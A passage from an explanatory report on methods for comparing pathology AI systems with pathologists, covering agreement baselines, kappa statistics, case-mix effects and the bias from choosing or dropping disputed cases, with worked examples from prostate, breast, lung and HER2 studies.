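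This test is attractive because it matches a real situation. A patient's biopsy goes to whichever pathologist is on duty, and the treating doctor already accepts the differences between pathologists. An interchangeable AI would not add to those differences. But the test compares only one pair of readers at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of one AI repeating the same errors in ten hospitals, where ten pathologists would err in different directions.

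Gerardin and colleagues describe a version of the design in steps:

1. Set one pathologist aside and treat the others as the comparison group.
2. Score that pathologist against each member of the group in turn, and average the results.
3. Score the AI against the same members on the same images, and average the results.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat with each pathologist set aside, then average the differences.

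The AI and the pathologist are therefore always compared with the same colleagues on the same images, even if each pathologist has marked only some of the images. To see how much the result depends on the particular slides, the researchers recalculate it on many random resamples of the slides.

They tried the method on AI models that label tissue and cells in melanoma slides. Four pathologists marked 200 small areas of tissue and 315 smaller areas of cells. Most differences between the models and the pathologists were small, but the tissue model labelled too much tissue as dead and the cell model found too many plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The method can locate such faults because it gives a separate result for each type of tissue and cell, whereas a single overall score might have hidden them.

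### Pathologists' own differences as the baseline

The FDA's project on counting immune cells in breast tumours applies this idea to percentages. Its pathologists estimate how densely immune cells fill the tissue around the tumour, from 0% to 100%. Gallas and Elfer (2021), in *Pathologist Agreement from Quantitative Measurements*, define the two quantities to compare:

AI–pathologist difference = average of (AI's score − pathologist's score)²

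pathologist–pathologist difference = average of (one pathologist's score − another's)²

Both use scores for the same spot on the same slide. The square root of each average gives a typical difference in percentage points.

If pathologists' scores for a region vary around the group's average with variance v, the average squared difference between two pathologists is 2v. The average squared difference between the AI and a pathologist is v plus the square of the AI's distance from the group's average. The AI therefore matches the baseline of 2v if it strays from the group's average no more than a typical pathologist does. But one pathologist may stray upwards and the next downwards, while an AI could overestimate every tumour by ten points and get the same result as one whose errors are equally large but go both ways.

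The baseline also varies with the size of the estimate. In *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations*, 29 pathologists made 7,373 estimates for 640 tumour regions from 64 patients. The typical difference between estimates was 4.5 points where the average estimate was 10% or less, 14.3 points where it was 11% to 40%, and 26.3 points where it was higher.

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of regions from the lowest and highest groups. The typical difference between pathologists over the whole set is then 18.8 points, so an AI that typically differs from them by 15 points in every region seems to do better than they do. But in the regions with few immune cells, the AI differs from pathologists more than three times as much as they differ from one another.

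Gallas (2022), in *Exploring Pathologist-Pathologist Agreement as a Baseline for Algorithm-Pathologist Agreement*, concludes that researchers can't simply pool such data and apply standard methods such as correlation. He instead used cutoffs to check whether readers put a region on the same side of a given percentage, along with methods that use only the order of the scores.

The project, known as HTT, also uses agreement between pathologists to select its own experts, and its proficiency test defines "performance" as agreement with existing experts. Candidates must agree with each expert more closely than the two experts who agreed least did with each other, on regions both above and below a cutoff. This threshold is fairly low, and adding experts can only lower it further, because more pairs might disagree. Even so, Gallas (2024) reported in March 2024, nine months after the main study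 began, that 52 pathologists had inquired about taking part, five were active and four had not passed the test. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* offers the pilot data to developers whose reference comes from several experts.

### Prostate cancer grading

Prostate cancer is the most useful case for these methods, because pathologists often disagree about its grade and developers have tested many AI systems on it. Pathologists grade it with the Gleason system, which classifies the cancer's growth patterns from 3 (closest to normal glands) to 5 (furthest from them). They report the most common pattern first, then a second, so 3+4 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4. Since 2014, the International Society of Urological Pathology has sorted these scores into five grade groups.

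| Grade group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3 = 6 |
| 2 | 3+4 = 7 |
| 3 | 4+3 = 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

Studies of AI usually add a grade of 0 for tissue without cancer. Two pathologists can see the same patterns in a biopsy and still choose different groups because they estimate the areas slightly differently. For example, a biopsy that contains only patterns 3 and 4 belongs in group 2 if pattern 4 makes up 45% of the cancer, and in group 3 if it makes up 55%.

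AI systems came close to specialists on this task several years ago. *Artificial Intelligence in Urooncology* summarises a 2020 study in which Ström and colleagues trained a system on 6,682 biopsy slides from 976 men and tested it on 1,631 samples from 246 others. Its AUC for telling cancer from healthy tissue was 0.997, and its estimates of cancer length correlated at 0.96 with those of the reporting pathologist.

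The PANDA challenge, which Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, drew 1,290 developers. The organisers supplied 10,616 biopsies for training and tuning. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, the outside test used 1,071 slides, 741 from the United States and 330 from Europe. The best systems agreed with expert pathologists at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.93 on slides from the same sources as the training data. On the two outside sets, they scored 0.862 and 0.868, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*.

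Some of the drop from 0.93 to about 0.86 could come from differences between the experts who wrote the references. The 2025 study of three AI systems and three pathologists avoided choosing between experts by comparing graders in pairs. On 59 slides, the AIs' average agreement with the pathologists on Gleason scores was 0.77, and the pathologists' agreement with one another was 0.80, using quadratic weighted kappa. With linear weighting, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to the distance between scores, the AIs' figure was higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.66. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper describes the AIs' grading as indistinguishable from the pathologists', but 59 slides are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

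### Disputed biopsies and a random sample

In May 2026, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*. They ran the GleasonAI system on 10,366 biopsy cores, the thin cylinders of tissue that a biopsy needle removes, from 1,028 Swedish men diagnosed between 1998 and 2015. None of the laboratories had supplied training data. Most of the study used one pathologist, F.G., as the reference, and the AI agreed with F.G. at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86.

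Ji and colleagues also compared the AI with three pathologists on two subsets. On 548 cores, the pathologists' average agreement with their colleagues was 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67, and the AI's was 0.62. On 347 other cores, the pathologists' averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, and the AI's was 0.90. They conclude that the AI performs on a par with human experts.

The difference between the subsets comes largely from how the researchers chose them, which Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. F.G. first graded every core, and a second pathologist, L.M., then graded those in which F.G. had found cancer. When their Gleason scores differed, the core went to a third pathologist, M.F. The 548-core subset consists entirely of these disagreements, roughly 60% of the 908 cores that L.M. graded.

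The 347 cores come from 60 patients, 54 after exclusions, whom the researchers had picked at random in two counties, originally to compare reading on a screen with reading through a microscope. F.G., M.F. and a third pathologist, Os.A., each read every core, including the benign ones, which raise everyone's agreement. Across the whole study, the AI's kappa with F.G. fell from 0.86 to about 0.7 when the researchers counted only the cores in which F.G. had found cancer.

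Ji and colleagues compared each pathologist with the other two but the AI with all three, so the averages don't rest on the same comparisons. They also published the kappa for every pair, so one can replace each pathologist with the AI in turn, as Gerardin and colleagues recommend.

| Pathologist replaced | Years of experience in the specialty | Pathologist's agreement with the other two | AI's agreement with the same two |
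|---|---|---|---|
| **548 disputed cores** | | | |
| F.G. | 8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| L.M. | 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| M.F. | 19 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| **347 cores from random patients** | | | |
| F.G. | 10 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| M.F. | 21 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Os.A. | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

(M.F.'s 0.68 is the average of the published pair figures, while the paper gives 0.67.)

In both subsets, the AI did better than the least experienced pathologist and worse than the other two. The figures for single pairs are uncertain by up to about 0.06 in either direction, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

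The way the researchers chose the disputed cores also makes the AI look better. They kept only cores that F.G. and L.M. had scored differently, so these two pathologists' agreement with each other was bound to be low (0.53), which lowers both of their averages. The selection did not force the AI to disagree with either of them.

M.F. is the fairer comparison because M.F.'s grades, like the AI's, played no part in selecting the cores. M.F. agreed with F.G. at 0.75 and with L.M. at 0.61, while the AI agreed with them at 0.67 and 0.51. The AI was therefore clearly behind an experienced specialist on these difficult cores, although its average agreement of 0.62 falls within the range of the three pathologists' averages.

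The random sample is better evidence for Ji and colleagues' conclusion. The pathologists' average agreement with one another was 0.92, and their average agreement with the AI was 0.90. But the sample has only 54 patients, and two of the three pathologists agreed more with each other (0.96) than either did with the AI.

The typical grading of three readers may also differ from that of the profession as a whole. Ji and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which more than half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average in how often they gave the lowest grade. An AI whose grades are typical at one laboratory could therefore be an outlier at another.

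### When pathologists agree poorly

Lung adenocarcinoma grows in several patterns, and the dominant one helps determine the tumour's grade. Wang, Lami and colleagues (2025), in *AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)*, asked 13 lung pathologists from five countries to name the dominant pattern in 283 tumour regions, and gave their AI the same task. The pathologists' individual average kappas with the other readers ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. The AI's average was 0.42, higher than those of 8 of the 13 pathologists.

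The researchers also compared each pathologist with the majority vote of the other 12, and the AI again did better than 8 of the 13. They describe this as outperforming those pathologists, but the comparison measured agreement with the group, which was often divided. The pathologists reached no majority on 45 of the regions and gave up to four different answers on some. On the 238 regions with a majority, the AI's kappa rose to 0.58.

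Nine months later, three of the experienced pathologists assessed the same regions again, this time with the AI's analysis on the screen. Agreement between them rose from 0.37–0.40 to 0.67–0.78. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI makes the assessment less subjective. But pathologists who follow the same AI will agree more often whether it is right or wrong. As more pathologists use such tools, researchers will also find it harder to measure a human baseline unaffected by AI, especially if the AI under test resembles the one the pathologists use.

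A low baseline is also easy to match. *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides* (Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of AI model trained to find and classify single tumour cells in an inherited form of stomach cancer. The typical cells of this cancer are signet ring cells, in which a droplet of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. Five pathologists, all of whom co-wrote the paper, marked the same 19 images. The table shows the average F1 for pairs of readers.

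| Cells | Pathologists with one another | nnU-Net model | Faster R-CNN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical signet ring cells | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Atypical signet ring cells | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Other tumour cells | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| **Average of the three types** | **0.42** | **0.49** | **0.41** |
| Any tumour cell, whatever its type | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

If two pathologists mark equal numbers of cells, an F1 of 0.42 means that 42% of each one's marks match a mark of the same type by the other. The pathologists agreed fairly well on which cells were cancer but poorly on what kind they were, even though they used the same written definitions. On the average of the three types, the Faster R-CNN model was statistically indistinguishable from the pathologists. But it was clearly worse at the more basic task of finding tumour cells, where the pathologists agreed well enough to provide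 a meaningful standard.

The nnU-Net model did better than the pathologists' baseline in every comparison, although its lead for finding any tumour cell was negligible. The 19 images used for this focused on tumour lesions, so they hardly tested for false alarms in healthy tissue. On whole slides, which the researchers scored against a separate reference, those false alarms lowered the model's F1 to 0.38, compared with 0.47 when they counted only the areas with lesions.

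### When pathologists agree well

Pathologists agree much better on whether at least half of the cells in a lung tumour carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. In *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, Plass, Olteanu and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial programs on this task, Roche's uPath and one from Visiopharm. Six pathologists, five of them lung specialists and one in training, scored the same 51 consecutive cases.

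At the 50% cutoff, kappa between each pathologist and the median score of the other five ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. Against the median of all six, uPath reached 0.35 and Visiopharm's program 0.67. Both scored lower than every pathologist, although uPath had European certification for this cutoff and a pathologist had to select the tumour area for it by hand.

Here the pathologists were probably right, because the researchers could see some of the programs' mistakes on the slides. uPath counted macrophages, immune cells that can also carry PD-L1, as tumour cells, and both programs counted dead tumour cells as living ones. In one example, the pathologists put the share of positive tumour cells at 75%, Visiopharm's program put it at 60%, and uPath put it at 45%, low enough to move the patient to the other side of the cutoff.

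The size of the programs' shortfall is uncertain because there were only 51 cases. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) describes a newer system that runs several models on each slide and uses signs such as disagreement between them to choose slides for a pathologist to review. The study did use a reference, the average of three pathologists' scores for each of 114 slides, but it also tested whether the system's warning signs were associated with disagreement between those pathologists. A single confident score from an AI deserves less trust on a slide where pathologists differ widely.

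### A stable average with changing answers

Olayinka reanalysed breast cancer cell nuclei from a public dataset called NuCLS. Average agreement between the AI and five readers was 54.7% both with and without another algorithm's suggestions, but about a fifth of the paired readings switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI.

Olayinka aimed to estimate how often one fixed AI would agree with a new qualified reader on the same 1,144 nuclei, without treating any consensus as the truth. This extends pairwise agreement to allow for differences between the new reader and the five in the study.

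The AI called 593 of the nuclei positive and 551 negative. Because the split is nearly even, a reader who answered without looking at the images would agree with the AI about half of the time, whatever mixture of answers they gave. The average agreement of 54.7% was stable but only a few points above chance, with a kappa of at most about 0.14.

The individual readings were much more consistent than this suggests. Readers agreed with the AI both times in 45% of pairs and disagreed both times in 36%, so only about a fifth of the pairs changed. If agreement with the AI had been random on each occasion, about half would have changed. Much of the disagreement was therefore a lasting difference between the AI and the readers about particular nuclei, and averaging more readings by the same people would not remove it.

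Olayinka's statistical models also showed almost no difference between the two conditions, but the study had set no margin for equivalence, and Olayinka does not claim that they are equivalent. The results may not hold for patients beyond the five in the analysis.

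## How does the mix of easy and hard cases change the result?

Overall accuracy is an average over all the slides in a test set. Adding hard slides lowers the average for both the AI and the pathologists, although neither has become worse at reading slides. The two averages may not fall by the same amount, so researchers can change which is higher by choosing different slides.

To see how, sort the slides into difficulty strata, which are groups of cases that are about equally hard. Then

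overall accuracy = sum over all strata of (share of cases in the stratum × accuracy in the stratum)

The accuracies describe the reader. The shares, which make up the case mix, describe the test set.

### Reweighting the breast biopsy study

The 75.3% agreement in the American breast biopsy study is an average of this kind. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included far more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see. The figure breaks down by the panel's four diagnoses as follows.

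| Panel's diagnosis | Share of readings | Readings that matched the panel | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 30.0% | 87.1% | 26.1 points |
| Atypia | 30.0% | 47.8% | 14.3 points |
| DCIS | 30.4% | 84.1% | 25.6 points |
| Invasive carcinoma | 9.6% | 96.1% | 9.2 points |
| **All** | **100%** | | **75.3%** |

(The contributions add up to 75.3 before rounding.)

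The test set was 30% atypia and 10% invasive cancer, whereas in everyday practice 4% to 10% of breast biopsies show atypia and nearly a quarter show invasive cancer. Some news reports ignored this difference. In the interview *Pathologists Often Disagree On Atypia or DCIS in Breast Biopsies* (2016), Elmore objected to the claim that "as many as one-in-four biopsies are incorrectly diagnosed", because the test set was weighted heavily towards the two hardest categories.

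Her team published a corrected estimate in 2016 that combined the study's results with registry data on how common each diagnosis is among American women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, they estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, and that pathologists would choose too serious a category in 4.6% of cases and too mild a one in 3.2%.

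Changing only the case shares in the table can't produce 92.3%. If a quarter of biopsies showed invasive cancer and the rest were benign, with no atypia or DCIS, agreement would be 0.25 × 96.1% + 0.75 × 87.1%, or about 89%. Any realistic amount of atypia would lower it.

The missing points must come from the benign cases. If pathologists overdiagnose 4.6% of all biopsies, and at least half of all biopsies are benign, they overdiagnose at most 9.2% of the benign ones and match the panel on at least 90.8%, compared with 87% in the test set. So the benign biopsies behind the estimate must be easier than those in the test set.

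The likely reason is that "benign" covers two kinds of tissue. Some benign biopsies show proliferative change, meaning the cells have multiplied without looking abnormal, and these are easier to confuse with atypia. In their simulation of second opinions, Elmore and colleagues explain that they had also included extra proliferative cases, which made up 48 of the 72 benign cases. If, for example, pathologists matched the panel on 99% of the non-proliferative benign cases and 81% of the proliferative ones, they would match it on 87% of this mixture. With twice as many non-proliferative cases as proliferative ones, they would match it on 93%.

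Reweighting therefore works only if the cases in each stratum are as difficult in the test as in practice. The estimate also applies only to women in their fifties screened with film mammography. It assumes that pathologists see one slide per case and get no second opinion, so they may do better at work.

### What happens to each diagnosis

The case mix has an even larger effect on how much a patient can trust a particular diagnosis. In the next table, the middle column comes from the study's counts, and the last column gives the population estimates reported by The ASCO Post and by Levitan (2016), in *Substantial Variation in Breast Biopsy Diagnoses for Atypia, DCIS Cases*.

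| Pathologist's diagnosis | Panel agreed, test set | Panel would agree, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 68% | 97% |
| Atypia | 74% | 38% |
| DCIS | 81% | 70% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 88% | 98% |

The share of atypia diagnoses that the panel would confirm falls from 74% in the test set to 38% in practice, where benign biopsies are much more common. Even if pathologists rarely mistake a benign biopsy for atypia, there are enough benign biopsies that those mistakes outnumber the correct atypia diagnoses. In practice, the panel would reclassify 53.6% of atypia diagnoses as benign.

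A small loss of accuracy on easy cases can greatly reduce the share of abnormal diagnoses that an expert panel would confirm. In *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned pathologists to read the same 240 cases either through a microscope or on a screen. Those using a screen matched the panel 3 to 5 percentage points less often in each diagnostic category. After the researchers adjusted for how common each diagnosis is, the panel would confirm 38% of atypia diagnoses made with a microscope but 28% of those made on a screen. For DCIS, the shares were 70% and 57%.

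An AI could have the same problem. If its false positive rate on benign slides is 5 percentage points higher than that of pathologists, a laboratory that handles 700 benign biopsies gets 35 extra false alarms. This difference would look minor on a test set in which only 30% of the slides are benign.

### When the leader changes

Suppose that an AI is right on 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, while pathologists are right on 95% and 75%. If *h* is the share of hard cases, then

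AI's accuracy = 0.98 − 0.38h

pathologists' accuracy = 0.95 − 0.20h

The two are equal when 0.03 = 0.18*h*, so *h* is one sixth. The AI leads when fewer than one sixth of the cases are hard, and the pathologists lead when more are.

| Hard cases in the test set | AI | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 16.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 85.0% |

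A hospital that tested this AI on its routine cases, perhaps 10% of them hard, might report that the AI beat its pathologists. A university team that tested it on a collection of instructive cases, perhaps 50% of them hard, might report the opposite, and both results would be accurate for the slides tested.

Even when the AI makes fewer errors overall, it makes different ones from the pathologists. If 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, the AI makes 58 errors (18 on easy cases and 40 on hard ones), while the pathologists make 70 (45 on easy cases and 25 on hard ones). Whether the AI's result is better depends on the kind of errors, because missing an obvious cancer is much worse than giving a borderline lesion a neighbouring diagnosis.

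If the AI read the easy cases and the pathologists read the hard ones, there would be only 43 errors, but somebody would have to know which cases are hard before anyone had diagnosed them. Pathologists can partly predict this. In the breast study, they matched the panel on 81% of the readings they rated as less difficult and 62% of those they rated as more difficult. But they still matched the panel on most of the readings they rated as more difficult and disagreed with it on about a fifth of the others, so sorting cases by their ratings would send many to the wrong reader.

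The comparison becomes more misleading when the AI and the pathologists read different slides. Suppose an AI is right on 93% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, worse than the pathologists on both. It scores 90.7% on a set with 10% hard cases. If its developers compare this with an older study in which half of the cases were hard and pathologists scored 85%, the AI seems almost six points better.

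Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are in the test set, and specificity on which healthy slides are. Every reader will have a lower sensitivity on a set with many tiny or unusual tumours.

### An early AI that won on one distinction

*Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* (Mercan, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI with 87 pathologists on the biopsies from the breast study. The AI is far behind current systems, but the paper reports its results separately for three distinctions, which makes the effect of case mix easy to see.

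The system first used a neural network to label every point in an image as one of eight types, such as normal connective tissue or malignant cells. It then summarised the labels in one of two ways. One summary recorded the amount of each tissue type and which types lay next to each other. The other followed the outline of each milk duct and recorded the tissue in five layers inside it and five outside. A simpler program then used the summary to decide whether the tissue was invasive cancer. If it wasn't, the program decided whether it was benign and, if not, whether it was atypia or DCIS.

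The table shows the better of the two summaries for each decision. The last two columns show the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is what the accuracy would be if the two sides of each decision were equally common.

| Decision | AI's sensitivity / specificity | Pathologists' sensitivity / specificity | AI's average | Pathologists' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer or not | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
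| Atypia or DCIS, or benign | 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| DCIS or atypia | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The AI was worse than the pathologists at finding invasive cancer and better at telling DCIS from atypia. The averages were close for separating benign tissue from atypia and DCIS, but the AI recognised only 45% of the benign tissue, compared with 62% for the pathologists. Mercan and colleagues emphasise the result for DCIS and atypia, a distinction that pathologists find very hard. But atypia and DCIS made up 68% of the image regions in their data and are a minority of biopsies in practice. The AI called more than half of the benign regions atypia or DCIS, and this error would matter more in practice.

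Accuracy alone can hide missed cancers when few cases are invasive. Only 36 of the 428 regions showed invasive cancer, so a program that never diagnosed it would have been right 92% of the time. The version of the AI that relied on duct layers was 91% accurate on this decision but missed half of the invasive cancers. Mercan and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures don't carry over to clinical practice, so they report sensitivity and specificity.

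The pathologists' reported accuracy of 0.81 for separating atypia and DCIS from benign tissue is inconsistent with their reported sensitivity of 0.72 and specificity of 0.62, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two and can't be higher than both. The 2017 study also found that pathologists who read these cases on a screen recognised 82% of the benign ones, which is higher than the 0.62 specificity. The AI may therefore trail pathologists on this decision by more than the table shows.

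The comparison also favoured the AI. It was given regions that experts had marked because they showed the features behind the diagnosis, while the pathologists had to search the whole slide. The researchers tested the AI on one region at a time after training it on the others. Since the 428 regions came from 240 biopsies, some training regions probably came from the same biopsy as the test region.

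### How to decide which cases are hard

The examples so far assume that the cases are already sorted by difficulty. In a real study, researchers have to decide which cases are hard, and each way of deciding has its own bias.

Sorting cases by diagnosis, as in the breast study, is the easiest way to separate easy cases from hard ones. Anyone can repeat it, and registries also count cases by diagnosis, so researchers can reweight the results to match everyday practice. But a category's average can hide a wide range of difficulty, as the benign biopsies showed. The reference standard also determines which group a case falls into. If the panel wrongly calls a benign slide atypia, the error moves an easy case into the hard group, and every reader who correctly calls it benign is scored as wrong.

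Researchers could also use the training curriculum, calling a case easy if a pathologist in the first years of training should be able to diagnose it and hard if it belongs to a subspecialty. A major advantage of this rule is that they can apply it before anyone reads the slides, and it suits a test such as DALPHIN that includes rare diagnoses. But it mostly measures how much a human needs to know. A rare tumour with a striking appearance may be easy for a model that has seen enough pictures of it. Telling atypia from benign tissue is part of ordinary practice, yet the breast study's pathologists agreed with the panel on fewer than half of the atypia cases.

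Lesion size is a more objective measure of difficulty. The organisers of CAMELYON16, a contest for AI systems that look for breast cancer in lymph nodes, distinguished between larger and smaller deposits. In the German melanoma study, the experts failed to reach a majority far more often on thin invasive melanomas than on thicker ones. But small lesions can be hard for different reasons. A pathologist may overlook a tiny deposit that is obvious once someone points to it, and an AI that examines every part of the slide has an advantage there. It has no such advantage if the deposit is in plain view but looks ambiguous. Size also can't show which healthy slides cause false alarms, because they contain no lesion to measure, and it is unknown for any lesion that nobody found.

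#### Disagreement between readers

Many researchers call a case hard if readers disagree about it. This is reasonable, since disagreement is the most direct sign of difficulty, but the method is flawed when the same readers also provide the human baseline.

Suppose three pathologists and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors, and every case is equally hard. Researchers call a case easy if all three pathologists gave the same answer and hard if they didn't. All three are right on 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so 52% of cases count as easy.

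| Cases | Share | Each pathologist's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy": the three pathologists agree | 52% | 98.5% | 80% |
| "Hard": the three pathologists disagree | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The cases here are all equally difficult, and the AI and the pathologists are equally good. The researchers could still wrongly report that the AI does much worse than pathologists on easy cases and much better on hard ones, because the sorting put the cases where the pathologists happened to do well in one group and their mistakes in the other. The sorting didn't separate the AI's answers this way, because they played no part in it.

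In reality, some slides are harder than others, so sorting by disagreement picks up real difficulty as well as chance. Having other pathologists sort the slides easily separates the two. If three others had done the sorting in this example, the readers and the AI would have scored 80% in both groups. Any difference that remains after such a sort reflects real difficulty. The same readers can also read the slides twice, with the first reading used to sort them and the second to measure accuracy. The comparison in the prostate study in the previous section was circular, because two of its three pathologists had determined which cores counted as disputed by disagreeing about them.

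Selecting cases by disagreement is harmless when the aim is to find out why readers disagree. *Pitfalls in assessing stromal tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (sTILs) in breast cancer* describes a project that pooled 220 slides from three earlier studies of immune-cell counts and picked the 10% on which the pathologists' scores varied most. Slides chosen this way are poorly suited to measuring how often pathologists disagree.

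*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* is a more extreme example, because its 13 experts read only the ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. Local pathologists selected the cases, so the selection did not guarantee that the experts would disagree. Still, the results describe ten of the most doubtful biopsies a laboratory could find, so they can't serve as a baseline for ordinary work.

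*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* shows how much the selection of cases matters. It summarises a review in which Segnan and colleagues used 27 studies to examine how often pathologists misclassified benign breast lesions as DCIS.

| How the studies chose their cases | Benign lesions misclassified as DCIS |
|---|---|
| Consecutive, random or stratified samples (6 studies) | 0% to 3.2% |
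| Samples with extra cases of some diagnoses (5 studies) | 0% to 9.6% |
| Only cases sent for a second opinion (5 studies) | 0% to 34.5% |

The highest rate among studies of second-opinion cases is about ten times the highest rate among ordinary samples. Case selection probably explains most of the difference, but it may not explain all of it because each study used different pathologists. Comparing an AI's error rate on ordinary biopsies with the 34.5% could make the AI look misleadingly good.

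#### Cases that defeat an AI

Researchers can also call a case hard if AI systems get it wrong. Cino and colleagues did this in their study of skin photographs, where all five network designs misclassified the same 823 images. To see how many such images chance would produce, they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times and typically got between 0 and 3.

The six dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right on 66.2% of the easy images, which every network had classified correctly, and on 29.6% of the difficult ones. They recognised five of the eight basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, among the easy images and none of the 14 among the difficult ones. They also agreed with one another less on the difficult images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.46 on the easy ones.

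The easy and difficult images contained different mixtures of diagnoses, but this explains none of the fall in accuracy between them. Melanoma, for instance, made up 58 of the 152 difficult images with a majority diagnosis and 10 of the 74 easy ones. Based on the study's figures for each diagnosis, the dermatologists would have been right on about 70% of the easy images if those had contained the same mixture as the difficult ones.

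Incorrect labels are an unlikely explanation either way: the researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 images, and a biopsy had confirmed 245 of those. Poor photographs are part of the explanation. The dermatologists could not diagnose 18 of the 270 images they saw because the photographs were blurred or otherwise inadequate, and such images were more common in the difficult group.

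These results are good evidence that people and networks find many of the same images hard, but they can't show which of the two is better. The comparison is circular, as before, because the networks' own answers determined which images counted as easy or difficult. The networks were therefore right on all of the easy images, where the dermatologists scored 66.2%, and on none of the difficult ones, where the dermatologists scored 29.6%. A new AI that had no part in choosing the images could be compared with the dermatologists more fairly, though if it resembled the five networks, it would probably fail on many of the same images.

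### Leaving out the disputed cases

Some studies remove the hardest cases, usually because the experts could not agree on a reference diagnosis. In *Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Solution for Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2*, Krishnamurthy, Schnitt and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that gives breast cancers a HER2 score from 0 to 3+. Five breast specialists scored 120 slides from four sites to create the reference. On average, they agreed with one another on 72.4% of the slides.

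The researchers then kept only the slides on which at least four of the five specialists gave the same score. This left 92 slides, on which the AI agreed with the reference 92.1% of the time.

Four other pathologists, working without the AI's help, matched the reference 85.3% of the time, so the AI's lead at 92.1% was about 7 points. Its lead over the 72.4% agreement between specialists was about 20 points, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 72.4% covers all 120 slides, including the 28 that the researchers later removed because of disagreement. It also measures how often two specialists agree, which is normally lower than how often one reader matches a majority.

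That lead applies only to the slides that remained. The AI's accuracy on the other 28 is unknown because they have no reference score. Its accuracy on the full set would have been between about 71%, if it had been wrong on all 28, and about 94%, if it had been right on all of them. If it had been right on half, it would have been 82%.

Removing hard cases can also change whether the AI or the pathologists score higher. The AI in the earlier example is right on 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, while the pathologists are right on 95% and 75%. If 23% of the slides are hard, as in the HER2 study, the pathologists lead by 90.4% to 89.3%. If the researchers drop the hard slides, the AI leads by 98% to 95%. Dropping hard slides can instead put an AI at a disadvantage if it is unusually good at them. In the study by Mercan and colleagues, the AI's only clear advantage was in distinguishing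 atypia from DCIS, and leaving out disputed cases would probably have removed many of the slides behind that advantage.

#### Ten AI systems on the same slides

The Digital PATH project, organised by the American non-profit Friends of Cancer Research, compared AI systems for HER2 without filtering the slides by expert agreement. McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues report in *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models* that ten independently developed systems scored 1,124 images from 733 patients.

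The typical pair of systems agreed on whether a tumour was strongly positive (3+) for 97.3% of the images (kappa 0.86), but agreed on the full four-step score for only 65.1% (kappa 0.51). The systems agreed least on HER2-low tumours. When one system scored a tumour 0, another also scored it 0 only about 65% of the time.

Even without a reference, disagreement between systems limits how accurate they can be. When two systems give an image different scores, at most one is right. If they disagree on 34.9% of the images, their error rates must add up to at least 34.9%, and their average accuracy can't be higher than about 82.5%. The AI in the 2024 study reached 92.1%, but on slides that experts had found fairly easy. The two projects used different images and mostly different systems, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of filtering. It does suggest that an AI's score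 on filtered slides is a poor guide to its accuracy on tumours that are hard to classify.

McKelvey and colleagues traced most of the variation to how the systems interpreted the staining. The systems differed less in finding the tumour cells. The three pathologists in the comparison agreed with one another somewhat more than the systems did, but they varied too. Friends of Cancer Research's *New Digital PATH Project Manuscript Describes Agreement* calls for standard reference datasets, which would have to include the low-staining tumours to be of much use. A dataset with only near-unanimously scored tumours would test the systems mostly where they already agree.

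#### The case for leaving them out

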